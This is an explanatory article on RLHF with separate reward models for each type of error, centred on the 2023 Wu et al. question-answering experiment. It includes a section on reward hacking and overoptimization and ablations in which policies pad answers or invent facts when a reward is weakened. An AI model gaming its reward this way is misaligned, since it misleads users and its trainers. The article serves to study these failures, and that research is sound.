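# Training language models with a separate reward model for each type of error

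## How a learned reward trains a language model, and how it gets exploited

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is first trained on very large amounts of text, which makes it good at continuing text plausibly. Plausible text can still be false, unhelpful or irrelevant, so developers add a later stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In that stage, the model being trained, called the *policy*, writes responses, and a second model, called the *reward model*, scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable.

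Most RLHF uses one reward model, which gives each response a single score for overall quality. Since 2023, researchers have also tried using several reward models that each detect one kind of error, such as false statements, irrelevant material, or missing information. Some of these models score every sentence instead of the whole response. Whether this approach helps depends a good deal on how the scores are used in training, so this section starts with the usual single-model method.

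### Sampling, scoring and updating

People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The record contains only the preference, not which of these differences led to it.

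Developers then fit the reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts the annotator's choice. In the standard formula, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 5 to every score would not change these probabilities. OpenAI used this method for summaries of Reddit posts (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020) and to make GPT-3 follow instructions (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

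In each training iteration, the policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy. Two algorithms appear repeatedly in the experiments.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses an extra network, the value model, to estimate from a partial response how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more probable if they lead to more reward than estimated, and less probable if they lead to less. It also clips its objective, which removes the incentive to move the policy far in any one update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

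Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in DeepSeek's mathematics training). The algorithm then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the basic version, every token of a response receives the resulting number, so training makes every token of an above-average response more probable.

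Both algorithms normally come with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the model that training started from. In its simplest form the policy receives

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

for a response y to a prompt x, where π is the probability under the current policy, π₀ the probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.23 of its reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the policy close to the sort of text that the reward model saw in its own training. The usual arrangement, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to apply the reward model's score at the end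 of the response and to spread the KL penalty over the tokens. Some recent work drops the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so for mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker scores the answers in place of a learned reward model.

### Reward hacking and overoptimization

A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way the designers would not endorse.

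After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The company traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that one reward signal scored answers with creature words higher than otherwise similar answers without them. OpenAI removed the signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*.

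*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reward models have such gaps because they compress truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number. Responses of very different worth can then get the same score, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce. The survey's standard examples are long-windedness and flattery. This is a hypothesis for organising other people's findings, not an experimental result. Splitting the number into narrower rewards should mean less compression, but the survey also warns that a narrow, checkable signal leaves everything outside it unguarded. For example, a policy that earns reward only for correct final answers can guess them and make up the reasoning.

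*Overoptimization* occurs when training goes so far that true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a higher proxy reward strictly lowering the true one. In an early case, OpenAI's 2020 summarization project trained a range of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little training improved the summaries, but more made them worse, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. The project's final reward model also tended to favor longer summaries. When annotators had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

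Human judgement is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and found the same rise and fall in its scores. Their KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings.

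### One score, or three

A single score for the overall quality of a whole response is a *holistic reward*. Suppose someone asks why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, and the policy answers:

"The Moon turns on its axis once per orbit. One orbit takes about 24 hours. Twelve people have walked on the Moon, all of them American."

The first sentence is true and relevant. The second is false, since an orbit takes about 27 days. The third is true but irrelevant. The answer also never explains that the two periods match because the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin. A holistic reward model reduces all this to one score, perhaps 0.2, and an answer with quite different faults could get the same score. Basic GRPO then applies the same training signal to the good first sentence and the false second one.

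Three *error-type reward models*, each scoring one kind of error only, might produce the following. The numbers are invented.

| Text | Relevance, per sub-sentence | Facts, per sentence | Completeness, per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon turns on its axis once per orbit. | +1 | +1 | |
| One orbit takes about 24 hours. | +1 | −1 | |
| Twelve people have walked on the Moon, | −1 | | |
| all of them American. | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |

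Each column is a *component* of the reward, and each stretch of text that receives a score is a *segment*. The number of times a component pays per response is its *density*: here four for relevance, three for facts and one for completeness. Before adding the components up, the designer multiplies each by a *weight*. The sum of everything a response collects is its *return*. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the return here is

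w₁ × (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) + w₂ × (1 − 1 + 1) + w₃ × (−0.5),

or 0.5 if all three weights are 1.

Even this toy sum can give results that a designer may not expect. Doubling the weight on facts raises the return to 1.5, even though the answer contains a false statement, because two of its three sentences are true. One more true and relevant sentence would add 2 to the original return, four times what the missing explanation subtracts. Density therefore acts partly as a second weight, since a component that gives a reward at every sentence can outweigh one that gives a reward only once.

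OpenAI ran into a version of the weighting problem in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside several other changes. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The Moon example both splits the reward by error type and gives it more often, but a designer could make either change alone. The designer could use three error-type reward models and give each model's reward once, at the end, or keep a single overall score and give it after every sentence. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) made both changes for long answers, while other experiments vary them one at a time.

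Giving rewards more often does not ensure that only the faulty sentence is penalised. In the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, each token receives the sum of the normalised rewards from that point onwards. Applied to the facts column without normalising, this gives the tokens of the three sentences 1, 0 and 1. The error in the second sentence no longer lowers the reward for the third, but it still lowers the reward for the first.

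### Where the idea came from

Researchers were marking individual errors in machine-written text before anyone trained on such marks. In machine translation, a standard called MQM supplies a hierarchy of error types that evaluators can prune or extend, and *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) applied it on a large scale. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues used ten categories of error for news prose, including redundancy and incoherence, and collected more than 41,000 marked passages, or spans, from human and machine writing. Wu and colleagues drew on this work, which had found that people struggle to compare two long texts overall when each contains a different mix of errors.

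Marking errors is also hard. In the translations examined in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the spans that two human annotators marked overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. Language models did worse than people on most error categories and had particular trouble with rare ones. A reward model trained on such marks is unlikely to be more reliable than the marks themselves.

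The closest earlier example of this kind of training is Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter dialogue system from DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) breaks good conduct down into 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not making threats. Annotators tried to get the system to break a specific rule, then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a single reward model that takes a dialogue and the text of a rule and estimates the probability of a violation.

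Raters agreed more when asked about specific rules. When two raters judged whether a dialogue broke any specific harm rule, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one general rule against harmful statements, agreement on the same dialogues was 0.37. The rule-by-rule classifier also beat a general safety classifier when both were trained on the same 70% of 538 dialogues and tested on the other 30%. Given one dialogue with a violation and one without, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the general classifier 77%. With half the training data, the gap widened to 81% against 69%. These are small samples from one 2022 system, and the agreement figures cover only harm rules. In at least 19 of the 566 dialogues where people probed the general rule, they found harms that no specific rule covered.

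In training, though, Glaese and colleagues combined the scores into a single reward. They averaged the scores for all the rules, normalised that average and a separate human-preference score to comparable scales, and added the two together with small programmatic rewards for valid and concise output. The policy received this total only at the end of each statement. Including the rule scores did make a difference, since training on preference alone produced responses that people liked more but that broke the rules more often. But when one rule goes from certainly kept to certainly broken, the average over 23 rules changes by only about 0.04 before normalising, and the total doesn't show which rule was broken or which sentence broke it.

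## Three reward models for long answers: the 2023 experiment

Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for irrelevant text, one for false statements and one for missing information. They kept the scores separate and gave the policy each one at the point in the answer where the judged text ended, whereas Sparrow's designers had averaged their rule scores before the policy received them. Other researchers were still reusing the three reward models in 2025.

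### Marking the errors

The policy had to answer factual questions from supplied text. The questions came from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that often have more than one right answer. One asks who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July of that year, when Arthur Meighen took over, so a good answer names both and gives enough background to tell them apart. The human-written answers in ASQA average about 65 words. Wu and colleagues supplied Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts with every question, so the policy did not have to search or rely on what it had memorised. Their resulting dataset, QA-FEEDBACK, has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development (tuning and checking the models along the way) and 948 for testing.

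The policy was T5-large, a Google model with roughly 770 million parameters, which was small even in 2023. It first learned the format by imitating 1,000 of the human-written answers. The resulting starting policy then answered the remaining 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions.

The researchers reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualifying task on Amazon Mechanical Turk and chose 15 annotators to mark the errors in those answers. For each question, an annotator saw the passages, the policy's answer and a human-written reference answer. The annotator highlighted each faulty stretch of text and gave it one of five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, in conflict with the passages, or impossible to verify from them. The annotator also listed the passage sentences that the answer should have used but didn't, then rewrote the answer to fix all of these problems.

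The researchers merged the five labels into two error types. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence became one type, called relevance errors here. Conflicts with the passages and unverifiable claims became factual errors. A third type, missing information, applied only to whole answers.

Relevance errors made up 76% of the marked stretches of text and factual errors 24%. The factual share would presumably have been higher if annotators had also fact-checked the text they marked as irrelevant. Three quarters of the answers left out information that the passages contained.

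To measure how often annotators agreed, the researchers had two people mark each of 300 answers. The two rarely marked exactly the same boundaries for an error, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. The relevance model therefore scores sub-sentences, the factuality model scores sentences, and the completeness model scores whole answers.

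These percentages are not corrected for chance. If two annotators each labeled 75% of answers incomplete at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time, so 85% agreement is less impressive than it looks.

For comparison, the same annotators also gave ordinary preference judgements. For each question, they compared four answers in all six possible pairs and said which was better, with ties allowed. Marking errors and giving preferences each took about six minutes per question and cost about $1.65, although the annotators had a reference answer, which a developer with a new task would not have. Writing a long answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, according to ASQA's makers.

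*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* studied a different task, generating images from text, and found that in some settings detailed feedback led to worse models than coarse feedback for the same budget. Detailed feedback helped more in controlled settings where the researchers already knew which attributes mattered.

### Turning the marks into reward models

All three reward models started from Longformer-base, a network that handles long inputs and produces classifications or scores instead of text.

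To prepare data for the relevance model, Wu and colleagues split each answer into sentences, then split those into sub-sentences at commas and semicolons. The model receives the question and the answer, with a separator before every sub-sentence, and at each separator it predicts "has error" or "no error" for the text that follows. In the training data, a sub-sentence counted as faulty if it overlapped with a passage an annotator had marked. The researchers ignored marks shorter than five words, which tended to cover trivial text or to come from very strict annotators. That left 7,379 faulty sub-sentences and 8,059 clean ones. During policy training, each sub-sentence receives a reward of +1 if the relevance model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, regardless of how confident the prediction is.

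The relevance model does not receive the passages, because the researchers thought it would not need them. It also does not receive the reference answer, which the annotators had. Their instructions counted background information as relevant only if the reference answer used it, so the model has to predict which background an annotator would have accepted without seeing that answer.

The factuality model works in much the same way, but it scores whole sentences and receives the passages. If an annotator marked a sentence as irrelevant and moved on, nobody checked whether it was also false. Labelling such sentences "no error" would teach the model to accept false ones, so the researchers masked them, meaning that the model's predictions for them had no effect on its training. That left 1,600 sentences with a factual error and 3,411 with no error of either kind. In policy training, however,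 the factuality model gives +1 or −1 to every sentence, including irrelevant ones, which are the kind it had seen least.

The completeness model gives a whole response one score, which can be any number. It learns from pairs, using the same formula as an ordinary reward model, but no person compared the answers in these pairs. The researchers built them automatically from the annotators' corrected answers:

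1. For each sub-sentence of a corrected answer, they found the passage sentence that shared the most words with it. The sentences found this way served as a list of what a complete answer should cover.
2. They sampled four new answers from the starting policy and matched each of them to passage sentences in the same way.
3. They paired up the new answers. Within a pair, the answer that missed less of the listed information counted as the more complete one.

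This produced 6,821 training pairs. The researchers checked 50 of the matches by hand and found that more than 90% were correct, which they attributed to the starting policy's tendency to copy from the passages. Word overlap would be less reliable for a policy that paraphrased freely.

For comparison, the holistic reward model used the same network and formula. It trained on 14,981 pairs in which an annotator had preferred one answer overall.

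### The combined reward

During policy training, the reward for the token at position t is

r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T_kj] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log[π(a_t | s_t) / π₀(a_t | s_t)]

where

- x is the question with its passages, and y is the policy's whole answer;
- a_t is the token at position t, and s_t is everything before it, including the question and passages;
- k is the number of the reward model: 1 for relevance, 2 for factuality, 3 for completeness;
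- j is the number of the segment, counted separately for each reward model;
- T_kj is the position of the last token in segment j of reward model k;
- 1[t = T_kj] equals 1 if token t is that last token, and 0 otherwise;
- R_k(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives to segment j;
- w_k is the weight of reward model k;
- π and π₀ are the probabilities under the current and starting policies, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

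So each score goes to the last token of the segment it applies to. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole response, the formula is the same as in ordinary RLHF.

Wu and colleagues used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the policy answers the question about Canada like this:

"Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920, having once been a schoolteacher. Arthur Meighen then held the office until 1926."

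Borden did work as a schoolteacher, but the question has nothing to do with that. The last sentence is false, because Meighen lost office in December 1921 and returned only for a few months in 1926. Suppose the reward models catch both errors and the completeness model gives the answer −0.2. Leaving out the KL penalty, the policy receives:

| Token that receives the reward | Relevance × 0.3 | Facts × 0.5 | Completeness × 0.3 | Total |
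|---|---|---|---|---|
| the comma after "1920" | +0.30 | | | +0.30 |
| the full stop after "schoolteacher" | −0.30 | +0.50 | | +0.20 |
| the full stop after "1926" | +0.30 | −0.50 | −0.06 | −0.26 |

The return is 0.24.

In the middle row, the token at the end of the schoolteacher remark earns a positive reward even though the remark is an error, because the sentence as a whole is true. This doesn't necessarily mislead the training. If PPO's value model predicted 0.8 at that point (for a relevant ending to a true sentence), then 0.2 is lower than predicted, and the update makes the remark less probable. The correction depends on how accurate the value model's estimate is.

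PPO also passes some of the credit or blame back to earlier tokens, and a setting called λ controls how quickly it fades. After a search, the researchers settled on 0.95 for the three rewards and 0.99 for the holistic reward. If no other discount applies, a surprise 20 tokens later counts for about 36% of its size when λ is 0.95 (0.95 to the power of 20) and about 82% when λ is 0.99. The holistic reward arrives only at the end, so its credit or blame has to pass back much further.

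The KL penalty can be comparable in size to these amounts. With β at 0.3, the value used for the three rewards, a token that has become twice as probable as it was at the start of training adds a penalty of about 0.21. The penalty for two such tokens is larger than the reward for a relevant sub-sentence.

The balance between the reward models also depends on how often each one gives a reward. The relevance model's training data contained between five and six sub-sentences per answer, so at equal weights the relevance model typically gives five or six rewards for each one from the completeness model.

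### What training changed

Wu and colleagues compared four systems: the starting policy, the same policy after training on the holistic reward, the same policy after training on the three rewards, and a T5-large model trained to imitate the human-written answers to all the training questions. Each reinforcement learning run used 80,000 sampled answers and took about 15 hours on two graphics processors. Using three reward models instead of one added about 1% to the training time.

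The annotators then judged answers to 200 test questions. They found that the policy trained on three rewards made fewer factual errors than any other system, and fewer relevance errors than the starting policy or the policy trained on the holistic reward.

Annotators judged completeness by comparing answers in pairs. The policy trained on three rewards gave a more complete answer than the policy trained on a holistic reward in 19.5% of cases and a less complete one in 9.5%, with 71% tied. It won 23% of comparisons with the starting policy and lost 11.5%. It won 22% of comparisons with the model trained to imitate all the human-written answers and lost 17%.

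Annotators rated the overall quality of the policy trained on three rewards better than that of the holistic policy in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5%, and equal in 45%. The holistic policy might have been expected to win on this measure, because it was trained directly on judgements of overall quality.

The overall result is weaker evidence than the completeness result. Overall, there were 61 wins (30.5%) and 49 losses (24.5%) on 200 questions. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly 30% of the time. A split at least as uneven as their completeness result, 39 wins to 19 losses, would occur only about 1% of the time. The 44-to-34 lead over the model that had imitated all the human-written answers could also easily be chance.

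The automatic scores on the full test set show a similar ranking. The relevance and factuality columns give the percentage of segments in which the corresponding reward model found no error, and the completeness column gives the average score from the completeness reward model. Rouge measures word overlap with the human-written answer.

| System | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
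| Starting policy | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| Trained on all human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Trained on the holistic reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Trained on the three rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Holistic training made the answers more factual and complete but less relevant. The share of clean sub-sentences fell from 51.3% to 48.2%, and the human annotators also found the answers less relevant. In the Canadian example, the starting policy wrongly put Meighen in office continuously from 1920 to 1926. The policy trained on the holistic reward gave his two terms correctly but added the years in which he led the Conservative Party. The policy trained on three rewards gave only the two terms.

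One likely reason is that longer answers tend to be more complete but also to contain more padding. If annotators mostly preferred longer answers, the holistic reward would have increased both completeness and padding. Wu and colleagues suggest more generally that the three rewards worked better because they were more specific and closer to the text they judged.

Even so, the separate relevance reward only prevented a decline. By the automatic score, half of the sub-sentences were faulty both before and after training. The researchers attribute this to competition between the three rewards, which they also saw when they changed the weights or left one reward model out.

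### How accurate the reward models were

On the development questions, accuracy was 69.6% for the relevance model, 77.8% for factuality, 70.9% for completeness and 57.2% for the holistic model. Wu and colleagues cite the gap between the completeness and holistic models to support their view that overall quality is harder to judge than one specific fault. They may well be right, but the four models performed different tasks, and their labels came from different sources.

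| Reward model | What it predicts | Source of the right answer | Accuracy | Accuracy of a trivial guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does this sub-sentence have an error? | Annotators' marks | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Factuality | Does this sentence have an error? | Annotators' marks | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | Which of two answers is more complete? | Word matching with a corrected answer | 70.9% | 50% |
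| Holistic | Which of two answers is better overall? | Annotators' preferences | 57.2% | 50% |

For the first two rows, a trivial guess means always predicting "no error". The figures are calculated as if errors were as common in the development data as in the training data. The factuality model has the highest accuracy of the four, but it beats the trivial guess by only about 10 points, while the relevance model beats it by about 17.

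Completeness and overall quality are hard to compare fairly, even though both models choose between two answers, because their labels were made differently. The completeness labels came from a mechanical rule that always gives the same result for the same text. The preferences came from people comparing four answers that the same small policy had written to the same question. Such answers are often close in quality, and another annotator might have chosen differently. No reward model can predict those disagreements. In a fairer test, people would judge which of two answers is more complete, and each reward model would be scored on how well it predicts people's judgements on its own question.

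The researchers examined 20 sub-sentences that the relevance model had got wrong, and all of them involved background information. The model rarely failed to recognise a direct answer as relevant. This pattern would be expected if the annotators were checking background against a reference answer that the model never received. The factuality model tended to go wrong on sentences that heavily rephrased the passages instead of copying them, but it caught more than 80% of the errors in direct answers, where most factual errors occurred.

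More accurate reward models would not necessarily have produced a better policy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on the same dataset with Longformer reward models for the same three qualities in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. Policies trained against moderately accurate reward models did better than those trained against the most accurate ones. A reward model's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of answers, while the policy keeps producing new ones.

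### What the comparison can't settle

The three rewards differed from the holistic one both in being split by error type and in coming more often. Wu and colleagues did not test either change alone on question answering, so these results cannot show which one mattered. (A separate experiment on toxicity in the same paper kept to one type of error and varied only how often the reward came.)

The two runs also used different KL penalties, 0.3 for the three rewards and 0.2 for the holistic one, because the researchers tuned each run separately. That is reasonable practice, but the three-reward method also had weights for relevance and completeness to tune. The researchers chose weights that balanced the three rewards and let all of them rise during training.

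The holistic reward model was only 57.2% accurate, little better than chance, so the policy trained on it received a poor signal. Three moderately good error detectors beat one weak overall reward model in this experiment, but they might not beat a strong one. A larger holistic reward model trained on more preference data might have narrowed the gap.

The automatic scores also need care because they come from the same three reward models that trained the policy. Training is designed to raise those scores, whether or not the answers improve, so the rise in factuality from 74.9% to 81.6% is not independent evidence of better answers. The holistic policy's rise to 78.1% is more informative because that policy never trained against the factuality model. The two policies have nearly identical scores on Rouge, which is independent of the reward models, at 49.93 and 49.84.

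That leaves the human evaluation as the main evidence. It is a real check but not an entirely independent one, because the annotators were the same people whose marks had trained the reward models, and they followed the same instructions. Anything those instructions overlooked would be missing from both the training and the evaluation.

The experiment also does not show whether overoptimization set in. Wu and colleagues plotted the three rewards during training, but they did not plot an independent measure of quality against distance from the starting policy. They also evaluated the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during development. If a policy had started to exploit its reward model, this rule could have selected the version that exploited it most. The results are therefore consistent with three rewards being harder to exploit than one, but also with three rewards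 being just as easy to exploit and a better measure of quality at the start of training.

The researchers also tried ChatGPT on the same questions. Its answers were mostly concise and factual but left out the background that resolves the ambiguity, and its Rouge score was 40.92. They did not score its answers with their reward models, because those were trained on T5-large's answers and might not work on ChatGPT's. The same doubt applies, to a lesser degree, to their own policies, since the reward models learned from the starting policy's answers and training moved the policies away from it.

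The experiment used a small model that was given the right passages. A current model that answers from memory or runs its own searches makes different mistakes. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has to be set up again for each new task, because someone must decide which errors to look for and how finely to mark them.

### Later systems with one reward model per error type

Several groups have reused the three reward models unchanged. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) use them to study how a single system can offer different balances of relevance, factuality and completeness, and *Bone Soups* compares the three in pairs. Neither paper retests whether three rewards work better than one.

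*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) is a closer repetition, using image descriptions. Models that describe pictures often mention things that are not there. Jing and Du trained separate reward models for three versions of this error: objects that do not exist, wrong attributes such as colour, and wrong relations between objects. They used no human annotators. ChatGPT split each sub-sentence into single claims, and LLaVA 1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text, checked each claim against the picture. A sub-sentence counted as faulty if any of its claims failed. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, received all three rewards after every sub-sentence.

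Jing and Du also trained a policy with one coarse reward model in place of the three. These are the results on two tests of false descriptions:

| Policy | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with false content | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.76 | 67% | 81.0 |
| One coarse reward | 2.41 | 60% | 81.4 |
| Three error-type rewards | 3.09 | 36% | 83.4 |

The three rewards did better on both, so this experiment repeats the gain with a larger model and a different kind of task. The size of the gain is less certain. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, and the lead is just two points on POPE, which has 9,000 yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains. The policy also scored higher on FaithScore, at 91.2 against 89.5, but FaithScore checks single claims against the picture much as the training labels did, so it is not a very independent test.

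The object model seems to have mattered most. Removing it lowered the MMHal-Bench score to 2.31, slightly below the 2.41 achieved with the single coarse reward. Removing either of the other two models lowered the score less. The coarse reward scored whole responses, as is usual, so the comparison with it again combines a change in error types with a change in how often the reward is given.

Work on mathematics separates the two changes better, although it trains no policy. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, built six detectors for errors in the steps of a solution. The detectors look for:

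- contradictions of the question;
- contradictions of earlier steps;
- ignored instructions;
- miscalculations;
- false facts;
- invented facts.

To get training data, they had the language model Llama-3-70B insert errors of each kind into correct solutions. They then used the detectors to choose the best of 64 Llama-3-70B solutions to each test problem. A solution's score is the sum, over all steps and all detectors, of the logarithm of the probability that the step is free of that detector's type of error. A clean step barely changes the score and a faulty one lowers it a lot, so adding correct but needless steps cannot raise it. By contrast, the scheme of Wu and colleagues adds 0.3 for each sub-sentence that passes the relevance model.

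On MATH, a set of competition problems, detectors built on the language model Llama-3-8B gave these results:

| How the solution was chosen | Correct answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the 64 | 48% |
| Six error types, judged on the whole solution | 53% |
| One general error type, judged at each step | 54% |
| Six error types, judged at each step | 58% |

The last three rows used the same amount of training data. Splitting the errors into types and judging every step helped more together than either did alone. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, the result was 93% with six error types at each step and 90% with one.

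The six detectors' advantage may come from their number rather than their specialisation, since a group of networks often outperforms a single one whatever its members specialise in. Li and colleagues tried a single network that sorted steps into all six error types plus "no error", and it reached only 54%. But they found that it predicted "no error" too readily because each kind of error was rare in its training data, so the test doesn't fully separate the benefit of specialisation from that of having more networks. Training six copies of the general detector and averaging their outputs would have been a better control.

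Some of the six detectors mattered more than others. Removing the one for miscalculations lowered the result on MATH from 58% to 53%, just below the single general detector, while removing either the one for ignored instructions or the one for invented facts lowered it by two points. None of the detectors was especially good at finding its own type of error. Their average F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was only about 0.50 on the artificially inserted errors. They could still pick out better solutions from a fixed set of 64. But a policy in training would keep writing new solutions, and training would push it toward errors that such detectors miss. Li and colleagues did not test their detectors under those conditions.

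## What happens when the weights change or one reward model is removed

Wu and colleagues retrained their policy with higher and lower weights on relevance, and with one of the three reward models removed at a time. They presented the weight changes as a way to customise a model for users who want shorter or longer answers. The runs also show what a policy exploits when a reward is too weak or missing.

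### Three weights for relevance

The researchers kept the weights for factuality (0.5) and completeness (0.3) and tried three weights for relevance. The middle one, 0.3, is the setting behind their main results. On the test questions, the three policies scored as follows:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.92 |
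| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.63 |

A higher relevance weight made answers shorter and more relevant, but less factual and less complete. The researchers also read the answers to 30 random questions, and 24 fitted this pattern.

One question was when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side. All three policies copied their answers almost word for word from the passages. At a weight of 0.4, the answer covered the secret French supplies of 1775, the 1778 alliance, and later help from Spain and the Dutch. At 0.3, the policy added a sentence about Britain declaring war on France in March 1778. At 0.2, it also named the two treaties that had led to the declaration.

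Nearly all of the extra length was text that the relevance model counted as faulty. Multiplying each average length by the share of clean sub-sentences gives about 48, 51 and 47 tokens of clean text at the three settings. The faulty text grows from 27 tokens to 48 and then 63. (This assumes that clean and faulty sub-sentences are equally long on average.)

Much of the rise in factuality probably comes from longer answers rather than fewer errors. When the weight fell from 0.4 to 0.3, answers became 32% longer and the share of faulty sentences fell from 24% to 18.4%. If the number of errors per answer had stayed the same, the share would have been about 18.2%, so the policy probably made just as many errors and added more true sentences. Between 0.3 and 0.2, the same estimate gives 16.6%, but the actual share was 14.0%, so the number of errors probably fell a little.

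### Training without one of the reward models

The removal results come from the development questions, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.

| Training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.69 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.76 |
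| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.31 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.08 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.92 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Its answers averaged 179 tokens, and the limit was 200, so many probably reached it. One question was how much it cost to raise the Costa Concordia, a cruise ship that ran aground off Italy in 2012. The policy's answer described the accident and the whole salvage operation, then gave the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, twice.

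This policy still received the factuality reward, yet its factuality score was lower than with all three rewards. Its total factuality reward per answer may still have been higher, because the score is the share of sentences that passed, while training raises the sum of the rewards. With all three rewards, 82.5% of sentences passed, so the average sentence received 0.65 before weighting (0.825 minus 0.175). For this policy, 77.1% passed and the average was 0.54. But its answers were 76% longer, so the total per answer was about 47% higher, if sentences stayed the same length.

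Without the factuality reward, the policy tended to answer directly instead of using the passages, and it often made things up. Its factuality score fell well below that of the starting policy. For example, its one-sentence answer about the Costa Concordia gave the cost of raising the ship as about $2 billion. In the passages, that figure covers the entire disaster, including compensation for victims.

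Removing the completeness reward had the smallest effect. The researchers describe the resulting answers as concise and factual but missing relevant information, although completeness still ended slightly above its starting level. In the Costa Concordia example, the policy left out the accident and gave the ship a handover date that the passages give for a sister ship, the Costa Pacifica.

The competition between relevance and completeness also appeared while the policy was training on all three rewards. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose, and factuality rose throughout. Wu and colleagues explain that a policy can make an answer more relevant by leaving things out and more complete by adding things. They rescaled each curve separately, so their plot shows when each reward rose or fell but not how the sizes of those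 changes compare.

### What one more sentence earns

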